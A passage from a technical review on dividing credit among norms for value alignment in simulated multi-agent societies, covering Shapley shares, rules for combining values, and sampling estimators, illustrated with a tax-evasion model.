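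The failed monotonicity checks for fairness and for the combined score don't alone prove that norms interact, since a norm that did the same harm in every coalition would also fail. But the tax rates in the fairness set do depend on detection, because they are harmful without it and indispensable with it. A designer who relied on compatibility by construction would have no reason to look for this dependence.

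## Sharing credit when several values count

A designer who cares about both equality and fairness must combine a final state's two scores into one before dividing credit among the norms. Montes and Sierra let the designer choose the combining rule, which they write as a function $F_V$ of the scores for a set of values $V$. This choice can change how credit is divided even when the norms' effects on each value stay the same.

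### Weighted sums and additivity

The simplest rule multiplies each value's score by a weight $w_v$ and adds up the results, with weights that are zero or more and add up to 1. The combined alignment of any coalition is then the same weighted sum of its alignments for the separate values. Since the Shapley formula only subtracts alignments and averages the differences, the shares combine in the same way:

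$$\phi_i(V) = \sum_{v \in V} w_v\,\phi_i(v)$$

This is the additivity axiom with weights attached. It lets a designer see what makes up a combined share. For example, a tax might have a share of +0.5 for equality and -0.3 for fairness. With equal weights of 0.5, its combined share is 0.10. The tax has a large gain for equality and a large loss for fairness, which a designer could miss by looking only at the combined share.

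The designer can also change the weights without running new simulations. If equality has a weight of 0.3 and fairness 0.7, the tax's share falls to -0.06. The share is zero when equality has a weight of 0.375, so people who disagree about the exact weights can still agree on the sign if their weights for equality are all above or all below 0.375. But these shares still describe the original norm set, and a search with the new weights might find a different one.

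Equal weights don't guarantee that values have equal influence. Montes and Sierra keep all scores between -1 and +1 to make values easier to compare, but the starting scores differ. In the tax model, equality starts at 0.34 and can rise by at most 0.66, while fairness starts at -0.59 and can rise by up to 1.59. With equal weights, there could therefore be more than twice as much credit to divide for fairness as for equality.

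### The same norms under three rules

In an invented example, norm *a* raises equality from 0.2 to 0.8, norm *b* raises fairness from 0.5 to 0.9, and neither norm affects the other value. Every run under a given coalition ends in the same state, so chance plays no role.

| | Equality | Fairness | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither norm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
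| *a* only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| *b* only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Both norms | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| **Share of *a*** | 0.60 | 0 | **0.30** | **0.42** | **0.45** |
| **Share of *b*** | 0 | 0.40 | **0.20** | **0.20** | **0.15** |
| **Interaction** | 0 | 0 | **0** | **0.24** | **0.30** |

Under the mean, each norm gets half of its effect on the value it serves. Under the product, the credit for raising equality depends on how fair the society already is. Norm *a* adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 if it comes first and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 if it comes after *b*, so its credit is the average, 0.42.

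When the two scores are combined by taking their minimum, only the lower one counts. Norm *b* alone does not raise the minimum because equality stays at 0.2. Norm *a* alone raises the minimum to 0.5, with fairness now the lower score. Adding *b* then raises the minimum to 0.8.

The product has an interaction of 0.24, which is the two effects multiplied together (0.6 × 0.4). This interaction comes entirely from the combining rule, since neither norm changes what the other does in the society. A designer who looked only at the combined score might conclude that the norms reinforce each other in practice, as audits and fines do. Calculating the interaction separately for each value would prevent that mistake, because it is zero for both.

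Choosing between these rules is a moral decision. The mean is suitable if a gain in equality is worth the same however unfair the society is. The product is suitable if that gain is worth more in a fairer society. The minimum is suitable if only the worst-served value matters.

### The product rule in the tax model

The product that Montes and Sierra use for the tax model includes a correction for the sign:

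$$F_V(s) = \begin{cases} -f_{eq}(s)\cdot f_{fair}(s) & \text{if both scores are negative} \\ f_{eq}(s)\cdot f_{fair}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Without the correction, a state that scored -0.5 for both values would get +0.25, as if it served them well.

Because this rule is not a weighted sum, adding the shares for equality and fairness does not give the combined shares. Montes and Sierra therefore found little use for additivity. Their judgement fits the tax model but not the wider field, where weighted sums are common. For example, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) represents each agent's priorities by a weighted sum of alignments and cites several earlier works that do the same.

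The corrected product has another flaw. If one score is negative, raising the positive score makes the product more negative. The published results contain an example, although Montes and Sierra don't comment on it:

| | Equality | Fairness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.34 | -0.59 | -0.22 |
| Norm set optimised for equality | 0.95 | -0.28 | -0.26 |

The second norm set is better for both values but has a lower combined score, so under this rule a norm can lose credit for improving the society. This may help explain why the tax rates got no credit in the combination column. Taxes without detection probably raise equality while fairness is still negative, which lowers the product.

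A designer could avoid the problem by rescaling both scores to between 0 and 1 before multiplying them, so that a rise in either score never lowers the product. By a rough calculation from the averages, the baseline would then score 0.14 and the equality set 0.35.

### Value compatibility

Montes and Sierra also assess how well a norm set serves several values without merging the scores of each final state. They call values compatible to degree $d$ under a norm set if its alignment with every one of them is at least $d$. The highest such degree is the lowest of the alignments:

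$$d_{max} = \min_{v \in V} \mathrm{Algn}_{N,v}$$

They calculated the alignments of the three norm sets they had already found, then searched for a fourth whose lowest alignment is as high as possible.

| Aim of the search | Equality | Fairness | Compatibility | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | -0.28 | -0.28 | -0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
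| Compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The equality set lets most evaders become the richest people in the society. The fairness set does much better on equality than the equality set does on fairness, because its uneven redistribution happens to narrow the gap between rich and poor. The fourth set improves compatibility only slightly over the product set, from 0.71 to 0.74, with equality 0.03 higher and fairness 0.14 lower. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that one could see this as little improvement.

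The Shapley formula would also work with compatibility as each coalition's score, although Montes and Sierra don't try this. For the fourth set, the norms' shares would add up to 1.33, the gain from the baseline's -0.59 to 0.74. These shares would differ from credit for alignment under a minimum rule, because the two calculations average at different stages.

Suppose that half of all runs end with equality at 1 and fairness at 0, and the other half end the other way round. Each value has an expected score of 0.5, so compatibility is 0.5. But the lower score is 0 in every run, so the expected minimum is 0. In general,

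$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{v} f_v\right] \le \min_{v}\, \mathbb{E}\left[f_v\right]$$

Suppose a further norm makes both values score 1 together in half the runs and 0 together in the other half. The expected scores remain at 0.5, so the norm adds nothing to compatibility or to a weighted sum, which depends only on the expected scores. But it raises the expected minimum from 0 to 0.5.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where software learns to pursue several goals by trial and error, face the same choice. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends averaging each goal's results across runs before combining them if the user benefits from many runs, and combining them within each run before averaging if the user depends on a single run. The order makes no difference for weighted sums, but it can change which behaviour is best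 under other rules. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) gives the example of requiring a minimum result for every goal.

Combining the scores within each run seems more appropriate for a country's tax code, because the country experiences only one run. Compatibility is easier to defend for a platform that applies the same norms to many separate groups, where the goal is for each value to score well on average.

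Both approaches can leave out what happens before the end of a run. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third option, which applies the combining rule at every step and adds up the results. This is useful when a combination of conditions is dangerous even for a moment. For norms, it would penalise a society that was briefly both very unequal and very unfair, even if it recovered by the last move.

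### Keeping the values separate

A designer can also postpone the decision about how to combine the values. In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani treat each value as a separate objective. Their system, NOVA, uses evolutionary algorithms to look for norm sets that can't be improved on one value without doing worse on another. These norm sets form a Pareto front, which shows the available trade-offs.

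Riad and colleagues tested NOVA on two versions of the tax model, one with equality and fairness and one with five values. In the five-value version, the government wants equality, the middle wealth group wants fairness, and the richest group wants a larger share of total wealth. The second richest group wants to gain from redistribution, the poorest group wants a low tax rate, and the remaining group has no value of its own.

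The agents then vote on the norm sets that the search found. Each agent picks a norm at random as its priority and votes for the norm set whose setting of that norm is best for its wealth group. The vote therefore depends on the settings of individual norms, not directly on the agents' values.

For the version with two values, Riad and colleagues report a norm set that scores 0.86 for equality and 0.80 for fairness, which would be more compatible than any Montes and Sierra found. But its redistribution shares add up to 276%, above the model's limit of 100%, and its probability of catching evaders is 92%, above the limit of 50%. The reported scores therefore cannot be reliably compared with those of Montes and Sierra.

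Riad and colleagues don't calculate Shapley shares, but doing so would give each norm a vector of shares, one per value. In the example with norms *a* and *b*, the vector (equality first) is (0.60, 0) for *a* and (0, 0.40) for *b*. Any choice of weights for the values turns each vector into a single combined share.

Vectors don't always rank the norms. Norm *a* is better for equality and *b* is better for fairness, so neither ranks higher until somebody chooses weights. Without weights, one norm ranks above another only if its share is at least as high for every value and higher for at least one.

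The vectors also don't contain enough information for the product or the minimum. If fairness rose from 0.1 to 0.5 instead of from 0.5 to 0.9, both vectors would stay the same, but *a*'s share under the product would drop from 0.42 to 0.18 and *b* would overtake it with 0.20. The designer should store the scores for every value at the end of every simulated run, to be able to try any combining rule later without repeating the simulations.

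### Disagreement over weights and meanings

People may disagree about how much a value matters or about what it means. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) represents these disagreements separately. Each person has a list of weights for the values and a table that rates every option by every value. In the paper's example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing. One friend rates the private car 7 out of 7 for safety and another rates it 1, and the friends' weights for safety range from 0.2 to 0.6.

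If people disagree only about weights, one vector of shares per norm is enough, because each group can apply its own weights to it. The invented tax has shares of +0.5 for equality and -0.3 for fairness. A group that weights equality at 0.9 and fairness at 0.1 would credit the tax with 0.42, and an equally large group with the reverse weights would credit it with -0.22. The average is 0.10, which represents neither group's view.

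Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues make a similar objection to earlier methods that produce a single consensus for a whole population. Their method sorts people into groups whose members can accept common weights and ratings. They applied it to 876 participants in a Dutch municipality's consultation on energy policy. The method produced between 1 and 45 groups, depending on how far people were willing to move from their own views. With eight groups, one group ranked the option of becoming the country's sustainable energy provider first, and another ranked it last.

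Separate agreements could help the municipality offer different policies in different areas. But a national tax code applies to everyone, so the groups would still have to settle on one norm set. Reporting the shares by group would at least show which norms the groups disagree about.

When people disagree about what a value means, each definition needs its own scoring function. The fairness score in the tax model measures only where evaders end up, but someone else might call a tax code fair only if honest taxpayers don't become poor. The norm set optimised for fairness leaves most law-abiding citizens in the lower half of the wealth range, so some of its norms could earn credit under the first definition and lose it under the second. The designer can treat the two definitions as separate values and give each norm a share of the credit for each.

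Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that people in a society nearly agree on what their values mean and differ mainly in how much weight they give each one. The researchers think this is true in medicine, but the assumption is harder to accept for a value like fairness in tax policy.

If the designer merges everyone's views, the result can depend on whether they combine the values or the agents first. Sierra and colleagues point out that the order makes no difference with plain averages, but may with other rules. Suppose one agent scores an outcome 1 for equality and 0 for fairness, and another scores it 0 for equality and 1 for fairness. Taking each agent's lower score and then averaging gives 0, while averaging the agents' scores for each value and then taking the lower average gives 0.5. A norm that produced this outcome from a starting point of zero would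 get no credit from the first method and 0.5 from the second.

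## The cost of exact calculation and how sampling reduces it

Calculating exact Shapley shares requires the alignment of every coalition, and each additional norm doubles the number of coalitions. With $n$ norms, the sum for one norm has $2^{n-1}$ terms, each the difference between two alignments. The sums for different norms use the same alignments, so a designer who stores them has to calculate only $2^n$ of them for all the shares. For the four norms of the tax model, that means calculating 16 alignments instead of 64.

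| Norms | Alignments | Runs at 500 per alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512,000 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 32.8 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524 million |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 537 billion |

The search that finds the norm set is also expensive. In the tax model, it could use up to 100 candidates × 500 rounds × 500 runs, or 25 million runs, so the 8,000 runs needed for the shares hardly matter. With the same search budget, dividing the credit exactly would cost more than the search from 16 norms onwards. (A larger model would probably need a longer search too, which would move this point up.)

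Montes and Sierra calculated each norm's share from the exact formula, without sampling coalitions, and left scaling the method to future work. They say their brute-force check for monotonicity was feasible because the model has few parameters, but the number of coalitions depends only on the number of norms. If each of the five tax rates were a separate norm, the model would still have twelve parameters, but it would have eight norms and 256 coalitions.

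### Why no shortcut works for every norm set

Some games have a formula that gives exact shares without evaluating every coalition. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, give the example of cities that share the income from the highways between them. A coalition earns the income from every highway that connects two of its members. Each city's Shapley value is half the income from the highways that end there, so computing the shares of all $n$ cities takes only about $n^2$ additions. For norms, this corresponds to a set in which only pairs have dividends and the designer already knows those dividends.

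Other games have an equally short description but no known fast solution. In a weighted majority game, each player has a whole-number weight, and a coalition has value 1 if it holds more than half of the total weight and 0 otherwise. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that computing the Shapley value in these games is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known method solves such problems in time that grows only as a power of $n$.

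In an invented example, five norms strengthen enforcement by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1 points, and alignment rises from 0 to 1 once more than half of the 11 points are in force. The last norm makes a difference only when it joins norms worth exactly 5 points. Two coalitions meet this condition, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, and each has a weight of 1/30 in the Shapley formula, so the norm's share is 2/30. Calculating this share means counting the ways to pick from the other four norms so that their points add up to exactly half of those norms' total of 10. Even checking whether the norm is null, meaning that it never makes a difference, requires finding out whether any such selection exists, which is a hard problem when there are many norms.

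A simulator can contain a threshold like this one, so a method that was fast and exact for every simulator would also solve these counting problems. But exact calculation is easier for some norm sets. In the tax model, if the fine is a fraction of the evaded tax, all eight coalitions without the tax rates have the same alignment as the baseline, and the fine has no effect without detection. Only seven alignments can then differ, so the designer would need 3,500 runs instead of 8,000. If 20 norms fall into two groups of ten and no norm interacts with the other group, the designer can handle each group separately and needs 2,047 alignments instead of over a million.

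Deng and Papadimitriou also stress that such results depend on how the game is described. If someone has already listed the values of all $2^n$ coalitions, computing the shares is fast relative to the length of the list. For norms, producing that list by simulation is the slow part.

The result for majority games applies to exact shares. Estimating every share to within a fixed margin, such as 0.05, is much easier. Musco and Witter (2024) point out in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that estimating each share to within a fixed percentage of its size is hard again, because a very small share would then need an extremely small margin.

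### Sampling orders

A Shapley share is an average over all orders in which the norms could be added, so a designer can estimate it from a random sample of orders. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, developed this approach for cooperative games. Applied to norms, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a random order of the norms, with every order equally likely.
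2. Start from the baseline and bring the norms into force in that order, measuring alignment at the start and after each addition.
3. Record how much alignment changes when each norm joins.
4. Repeat with new random orders, then average the recorded changes for each norm.

One order of $n$ norms gives a marginal contribution for every norm and requires computing $n+1$ alignments. The estimates from sampled orders are unbiased (correct on average) and consistent (they approach the true shares as the number of orders grows), according to *Sampling techniques for the approximation of solutions for TU games*.

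Suppose that a designer samples four orders for the earlier example of audits (A), fines (F) and reports (R).

| Sampled order | Audits | Fines | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, A, R | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| R, A, F | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A, F, R | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| R, F, A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Estimated share** | **0.2** | **0.6** | **0** |
| True share | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0.133 |

The estimates add up to exactly 0.8 because the contributions in each order add up to the whole gain. But reports get no credit, since the sample happens to leave out the only order in which they contribute. A larger sample would almost certainly include it.

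### How many orders are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of independent random numbers differs much from its expected value. It requires only that the numbers stay within a known range. Alignment lies between -1 and +1, so a marginal contribution lies between -2 and +2, a range of width 4. With $m$ sampled orders, the estimate $\hat\phi_i$ of a norm's share $\phi_i$ satisfies

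$$P\left(|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{4^2}\right) = 2\exp\left(-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{8}\right)$$

The chance that at least one of the $n$ estimates is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $n$ times as large. To keep that chance below $\delta$, the designer needs

$$m \ge \frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

To keep the error below 0.05 on all shares with 95% confidence, we set both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 0.05. This takes 21,391 orders for 20 norms and 22,689 for 30. The number of orders grows slowly with the number of norms because $n$ appears only inside the logarithm. Halving the error takes four times as many orders, so an error below 0.01 with 20 norms would take about 535,000.

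For four norms, the formula gives a sample size of 16,241 orders, although there are only 16 coalitions. With so few norms, it is better to calculate the alignment of every coalition.

Sampling orders can't replace the check for monotonicity. With 20 norms, that check requires 10,485,760 comparisons between coalitions that differ by one norm. A sample of 21,391 orders covers at most 427,820 of them, or about 4%. If alignment clearly falls in one comparison, the norm set is not monotone, but finding no fall in the sample doesn't prove that it is. Without that proof, a designer working with a large norm set can't conclude from an estimated share near zero that a norm is null. Montes and Sierra don't recommend their check for general use.

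### One run per coalition

If each alignment takes 500 runs, sampling 21,391 orders of 20 norms would take 225 million runs, compared with 524 million for evaluating every coalition. But the designer needs only one run each time a coalition comes up.

Let $P$ be the set of norms that come before norm $i$ in a random order, and let $s_P$ be the final state of a single new run under $P$. Alignment is an expected score, so the expected score of that run is exactly the coalition's alignment. Averaging over both the runs and the orders therefore gives

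$$\mathbb{E}\left[f_v\big(s_{P\cup\{i\}}\big) - f_v\big(s_P\big)\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\mathrm{Algn}_{P\cup\{i\},\,v} - \mathrm{Algn}_{P,\,v}\right] = \phi_i(v)$$

A single run can give a very inaccurate score for its coalition, but these errors average out along with the variation between orders. The difference between two single-run scores stays between -2 and +2, so the Hoeffding bound doesn't change.

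| | 20 norms | 30 norms |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 21,391 | 22,689 |
| Runs per order | 21 | 31 |
| **Total runs with sampled orders** | **449,211** | **703,359** |
| Total runs with every coalition once | 1,048,576 | 1,073,741,824 |

The last row makes full enumeration look better than it is, because one run per coalition gives a poor estimate. For 20 norms, the standard error of a share could be as high as 0.10, compared with at most 0.014 for the sampled orders. The Shapley formula gives very large weights to the baseline, the full norm set, and the coalitions that are one norm away from either. Enumeration runs each of these only once, whereas order sampling runs the baseline and the full set in every order. A designer who preferred enumeration could run those 42 coalitions 500 times each, which would reduce the largest possible standard error to about 0.019.

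This argument works only if each order gets new runs. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) recommends storing coalition scores because random orders often contain the same coalitions. This saves work when the scores are exact, but if a stored score comes from one noisy run, the same error is reused every time the coalition appears and doesn't average out.

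Using more than one run per coalition also wastes part of the budget. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), a paper on approximating Shapley values, gives the variance of an estimate from $K$ samples with independent noise in each coalition's score:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_i) + 2\sigma^2}{K}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the norm's true marginal contribution in a random order, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in one score. Using $r$ runs per coalition divides the noise term by $r$, but the same budget of $B = Kr$ then pays for only $B/r$ orders. The variance becomes

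$$\frac{r\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_i) + 2\sigma^2}{B}$$

which is lowest at $r = 1$. If both variances are 0.04, for example, then 500 runs per coalition give a variance 167 times as high as one run per coalition for the same total number of runs. More runs per coalition make sense only if starting a new coalition is itself expensive, for example because agents first have to learn how to behave under it.

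The same formula suggests far fewer orders may be enough in practice than the Hoeffding bound requires. If both variances are 0.04, a normal approximation gives about 440 orders, or roughly 9,000 runs, for 20 norms at the same error and confidence. A designer can estimate the variance from the recorded contributions and stop sampling once the standard errors are small enough.

Small shares are still hard to estimate precisely relative to their size. With the same variances, reducing the standard error to 10% of the share takes 48 sampled orders for a share of 0.5 but 120,000 for a share of 0.01. Sampling can therefore separate important norms from unimportant ones quickly, but ranking the unimportant ones takes many more orders.

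### Where single runs fail

Single runs also work when the designer combines several values within each final state, whether by weighted sum, product or minimum. They fail for value compatibility, which takes the minimum only after averaging over runs.

In the earlier example, each run scores 1 for one value and 0 for the other, with equal chances, so compatibility is 0.5, but a single run gives 0. If the designer averages each value's scores over two runs before taking the minimum, the expected result is 0.25. With 500 runs, it is about 0.48. Sampling more orders doesn't correct this bias, because it affects every order.

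The bias could partly cancel when the designer subtracts one coalition's compatibility from another's, but it may not. It is largest when two values have similar averages and almost disappears when one is clearly lower, so a norm that brings two values' averages close together would get too little credit. Estimating shares of compatibility therefore still takes many runs per coalition. At 500 runs per coalition, sampling orders for 30 norms would take about 352 million runs, far fewer than the 537 billion needed to evaluate every coalition.

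### Shared random seeds

The formula from *TN-SHAP-G* assumes that the noise in different coalitions is independent. In a simulation, the designer can often reduce the noise in a comparison by starting the random number generator from the same number, called a seed, for both coalitions, so that they get the same random draws.

In the tax model, each agent would start with the same wealth in both runs. Each evader would also get the same random number at each move in both runs, and the authorities would catch the evader if that number was below the coalition's detection probability. Any difference between the two scores would then come from the norms, not from one run starting with poorer evaders.

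If the two scores each have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the noise in their difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, compared with $2\sigma^2$ for uncorrelated scores. With a correlation of 0.9, and with $\sigma^2$ and the variance across orders both at 0.04, the total variance per order falls from 0.12 to 0.048, so the designer needs 60% fewer orders for the same precision.

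The effect is clearest when a norm changes nothing, as when detection is added to the baseline. The difference between the two fairness scores is then exactly zero with shared draws, whereas with separate draws it would have a standard deviation of about 0.35, because the number of evaders who start in the poorest group varies by chance.

Shared draws leave the expected difference unchanged, so the estimate stays unbiased. The Hoeffding bound still holds as long as each order gets a new seed. If every order used the same seed, the shares would describe only one particular random society. The program must also tie each random number to a particular agent and move. Otherwise, an extra draw in one run would shift all the later numbers and undo the matching.

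The experiments in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) support changing the seed often. Each random draw of the uncertain data produces a slightly different game. The variance of the estimates was roughly inversely proportional to the number of games drawn, so ten times as many games cut it by about 90%. Increasing Monte Carlo iterations from 100 to 1,000 cut it by 40% to 90%. A shared seed likewise defines one random game, so using a new seed for every order is probably better than running many orders with the same one.

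### Choosing the orders more evenly

In a random sample of orders, chance determines how often each norm comes first, second or last. Stratified sampling instead fixes the number of draws for each position. The designer then averages a norm's contributions within each position and weights the positions equally.

In the example of audits, fines and reports, fines contribute nothing in first place and 0.8 in second or last place, so one draw per position gives their exact share. Audits contribute nothing in first or last place, but in second place they contribute 0.8 after fines and nothing after reports. Only their second-place contribution varies, so extra draws for audits should go there. In *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues divide the draws on a similar principle and report average gains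 of around 30%.

That may not be enough to justify the method for norms. If the designer draws coalitions separately for each norm and position, each marginal contribution takes two runs. Ordinary order sampling adds the norms one at a time, so 20 norms give 20 contributions from 21 runs, almost twice as many for the same number of runs.

Following every random order with its reverse balances the sample with less computation. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on this kind of paired sampling, proves that one order and its reverse give exact shares if players (here, norms) interact only in pairs. Each pair's dividend goes to whichever norm comes later, so it goes to one norm in the first order and to the other in the reverse, and each gets half on average. With 20 norms, this takes only 40 alignments if each is calculated exactly.

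The result no longer holds when three norms interact. In the example, the order A, F, R and its reverse both credit fines with the whole 0.8. A designer can still use reversed orders, but has to average over many pairs.

### Estimating all the shares by regression

Order sampling uses each run for at most two norms. Regression methods use each one for all the norms at once. They rely on the fact that the Shapley shares are the numbers $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ that minimise

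$$\sum_{\emptyset \ne S \subsetneq N} \frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\left(\sum_{i \in S} x_i - \left(\mathrm{Algn}_S - \mathrm{Algn}_{N_{bsl}}\right)\right)^2$$

while adding up to the whole gain. In words, the shares are the best attempt to predict every coalition's gain by adding up one number per norm. For audits, fines and reports, solving this problem gives 0.133, 0.533 and 0.133, as before.

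Kernel SHAP, a popular method in machine learning, solves the problem for a random sample of coalitions. Musco and Witter's version, Leverage SHAP, samples every coalition size equally often and adds the complement of each sampled coalition, meaning the players it leaves out. They proved that a number of evaluations proportional to $n \log n$ is enough for a nearly optimal fit. In tests on eight datasets, Leverage SHAP's error was about half that of an optimised version of Kernel SHAP.

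How accurately a nearly optimal fit recovers the shares depends on the interactions between players. Musco and Witter measure these with $\gamma$, the ratio of what the shares fail to predict to what they do predict, and their bound on the squared error grows in proportion to it. If the players' effects simply add up, $\gamma$ is 0. For audits, fines and reports, it is 2, so the unpredicted part is twice as large as the predicted part. In the experiments, all the regression methods became less accurate as $\gamma$ increased, which is a reason for caution with norms that depend heavily on one another.

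*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) handles interactions better by fitting a more flexible model. The method trains a model to predict a coalition's score from its members. It then calculates the model's Shapley values, which is fast for decision trees, and uses sampled coalitions to estimate a correction for the model's errors. The correction can be added to the model's Shapley values because the Shapley value is additive.

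If the same coalitions served for both training and correction, the estimates would be biased, because a model makes smaller mistakes on examples it has already seen. Witter and colleagues therefore split the sample into ten parts and correct each model only on the part that it was not trained on. They compared the methods with a budget of 40 evaluations per input feature, which would be 800 for 20 norms:

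| Method | Approach | Mean relative squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP | Samples orders | 0.00148 |
| Kernel SHAP | Linear regression | 0.00088 |
| Linear MSR | Linear regression with correction | 0.00054 |
| Leverage SHAP | Linear regression with better sampling | 0.00046 |
| Tree MSR | Decision trees with correction | 0.00014 |

Tree MSR's error was 11 times lower than Permutation SHAP's, but the test conditions may have helped it. For datasets with at least 30 features, the model to be explained was a collection of decision trees, which another tree model can approximate well. The evaluations were also exact, whereas scores from a simulated society are noisy. With very few evaluations, Tree MSR did worse than Kernel SHAP.

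Noise reduces the benefit of a better model. The variance of the correction depends on the squared gap between the model's predictions and the observed scores. With one run per coalition, that gap includes that run's noise, which even a perfect model of alignment can't predict. Averaging 500 runs for each of the 800 coalitions would remove most of the noise but take 400,000 runs, almost as many as the 449,211 that guarantee an error below 0.05 with sampled orders.

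Musco and Witter tested noisy scores and found that Leverage SHAP matched or beat the other methods they compared at low and moderate noise. But *TN-SHAP-G* reports that order sampling and Kernel SHAP can both fail to give meaningful results for shares that are small compared with the noise. Since nobody seems to have tried any of these estimators on norms, a designer could first test them on the tax model, where 16 alignments are enough to check the answer.

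## Whether the shares can guide the removal or revision of norms

Montes and Sierra intend the Shapley shares to be used as part of a loop. The designer inspects the shares and the compatibility of the values, changes the norms' parameters or the scoring functions if something looks wrong, and searches again. The loop ends when alignment is high and the other measures are acceptable, but Montes and Sierra don't say what makes a share acceptable. Sierra's 2025 keynote includes the same loop.

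Neither source tests whether the loop leads to better norm sets. The 2022 article reports only one search for each aim, and Sierra's slides show no second pass. The slides list how to assess the impact of a change in norms as an open research question.

A test of whether the shares help designers revise norms would need a control group. If designers look at the shares, search again and find a better norm set, the improvement might come from the additional search alone. The control group would get the same number of simulation runs but would not see the shares.

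If the search has already found the best settings for a family of norms, changing those settings cannot raise alignment, whatever the shares are. A second pass through the loop can find a higher alignment only if the earlier search missed the best settings, or if the designer adds norms or parameters or changes the scoring function. Alignment figures from different scoring functions are not comparable, so a higher figure under a new function need not mean a better society.

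### Shares and removal losses

A designer who wants to drop a norm could ask how much it contributes on average, how much alignment falls if it alone returns to the baseline, or how much alignment falls if the designer then re-tunes the remaining norms. The Shapley share answers only the question about averages. The removal loss, which is the fall in alignment when nothing else changes, can be very different:

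| Norm | Shapley share | Removal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 0.133 | 0 |
| Reports | 0.133 | 0 |
| Fines | 0.533 | 0.8 |
| Tax *a*, which overshoots when combined with tax *b* | 0 | -0.4 |
| Tax rates in the set found for equality and fairness combined | 0.00 | 0.83 to 0.88 |

The last row comes from the tax simulation, and the others come from the invented examples. In the simulation, the published shares add up to a gain of 0.83, but the reported alignments give 0.88. Tax *a* and the simulated tax rates both have a share of zero, but removing tax *a* raises alignment from 0.2 to 0.6, while removing the tax rates eliminates the norm set's entire gain.

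Removal losses can also mislead a designer who removes several norms at once. Removing either audits or reports alone leaves alignment unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 0.8, although their shares add up to only 0.267. Once audits are removed, the share credited to reports rises to 0.4 and their removal loss rises to 0.8. A designer who deletes norms one at a time therefore has to measure the remaining norms again after each deletion.

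Harsanyi dividends, the part of a group's gain that smaller groups inside it do not explain, show where the difference comes from. If $G$ is the set of norms to remove and $d(S)$ is the dividend of group $S$, then

$$\text{loss}(G) = \sum_{S \cap G \ne \emptyset} d(S) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i \in G}\phi_i = \sum_{S \cap G \ne \emptyset} \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}\, d(S)$$

Removing $G$ loses the whole dividend of every group that has a member in $G$, while the shares of the norms in $G$ count only a fraction of it. The loss equals the sum of these shares when the norms do not interact. If no dividend is negative, the sum never overstates the loss.

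It is therefore useful to compare a norm's share with its removal loss. If the loss is well above the share, as with fines, the norm mostly makes other norms work. If the loss is well below it, either other norms overlap with the norm, as with audits, or the norm interferes with them, as with tax *a*.

In a monotone norm set, where adding a norm never lowers alignment, the shares do at least limit the loss. Suppose that $G$ contains $g$ of the $n$ norms. In one out of every $\binom{n}{g}$ orders, the norms in $G$ all come last, and their contributions then add up to the whole removal loss. Their contributions in the other orders cannot be negative, so

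$$\text{loss}(G) \le \binom{n}{g}\sum_{i \in G}\phi_i$$

For audits and reports, the limit is 3 × 0.267 = 0.8, which equals the loss. For redistribution and the fine in the equality set, it is 6 × 0.04 = 0.24, or about 40% of the total gain. The limit quickly becomes useless as norm sets grow. For a group of five in a set of 20 norms, it is 15,504 times the sum of the shares.

The designer may not need any of these inferences. A designer who has calculated exact shares already knows how every possible deletion would change the alignment at the current settings. For the four norms of the tax model, the designer has a list of 16 alignments, one for each subset of the norms. This list is a better guide to deletion than the four shares that condense it. Shares could help with deletion only where the designer has estimated them from a sample and has no complete list.

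The same list also provides a check on the search. The baseline settings are legal, so every coalition is itself a norm set that the search could have returned. If removing some norms raises alignment by more than noise can explain, the search missed a better norm set. The overshooting taxes could not have come from a successful search, because setting tax *a* to its baseline gives 0.6 instead of 0.2. (Montes and Sierra do not mention this use of the coalitions, but it follows from their definition of the baseline.)

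### Re-tuning the remaining norms

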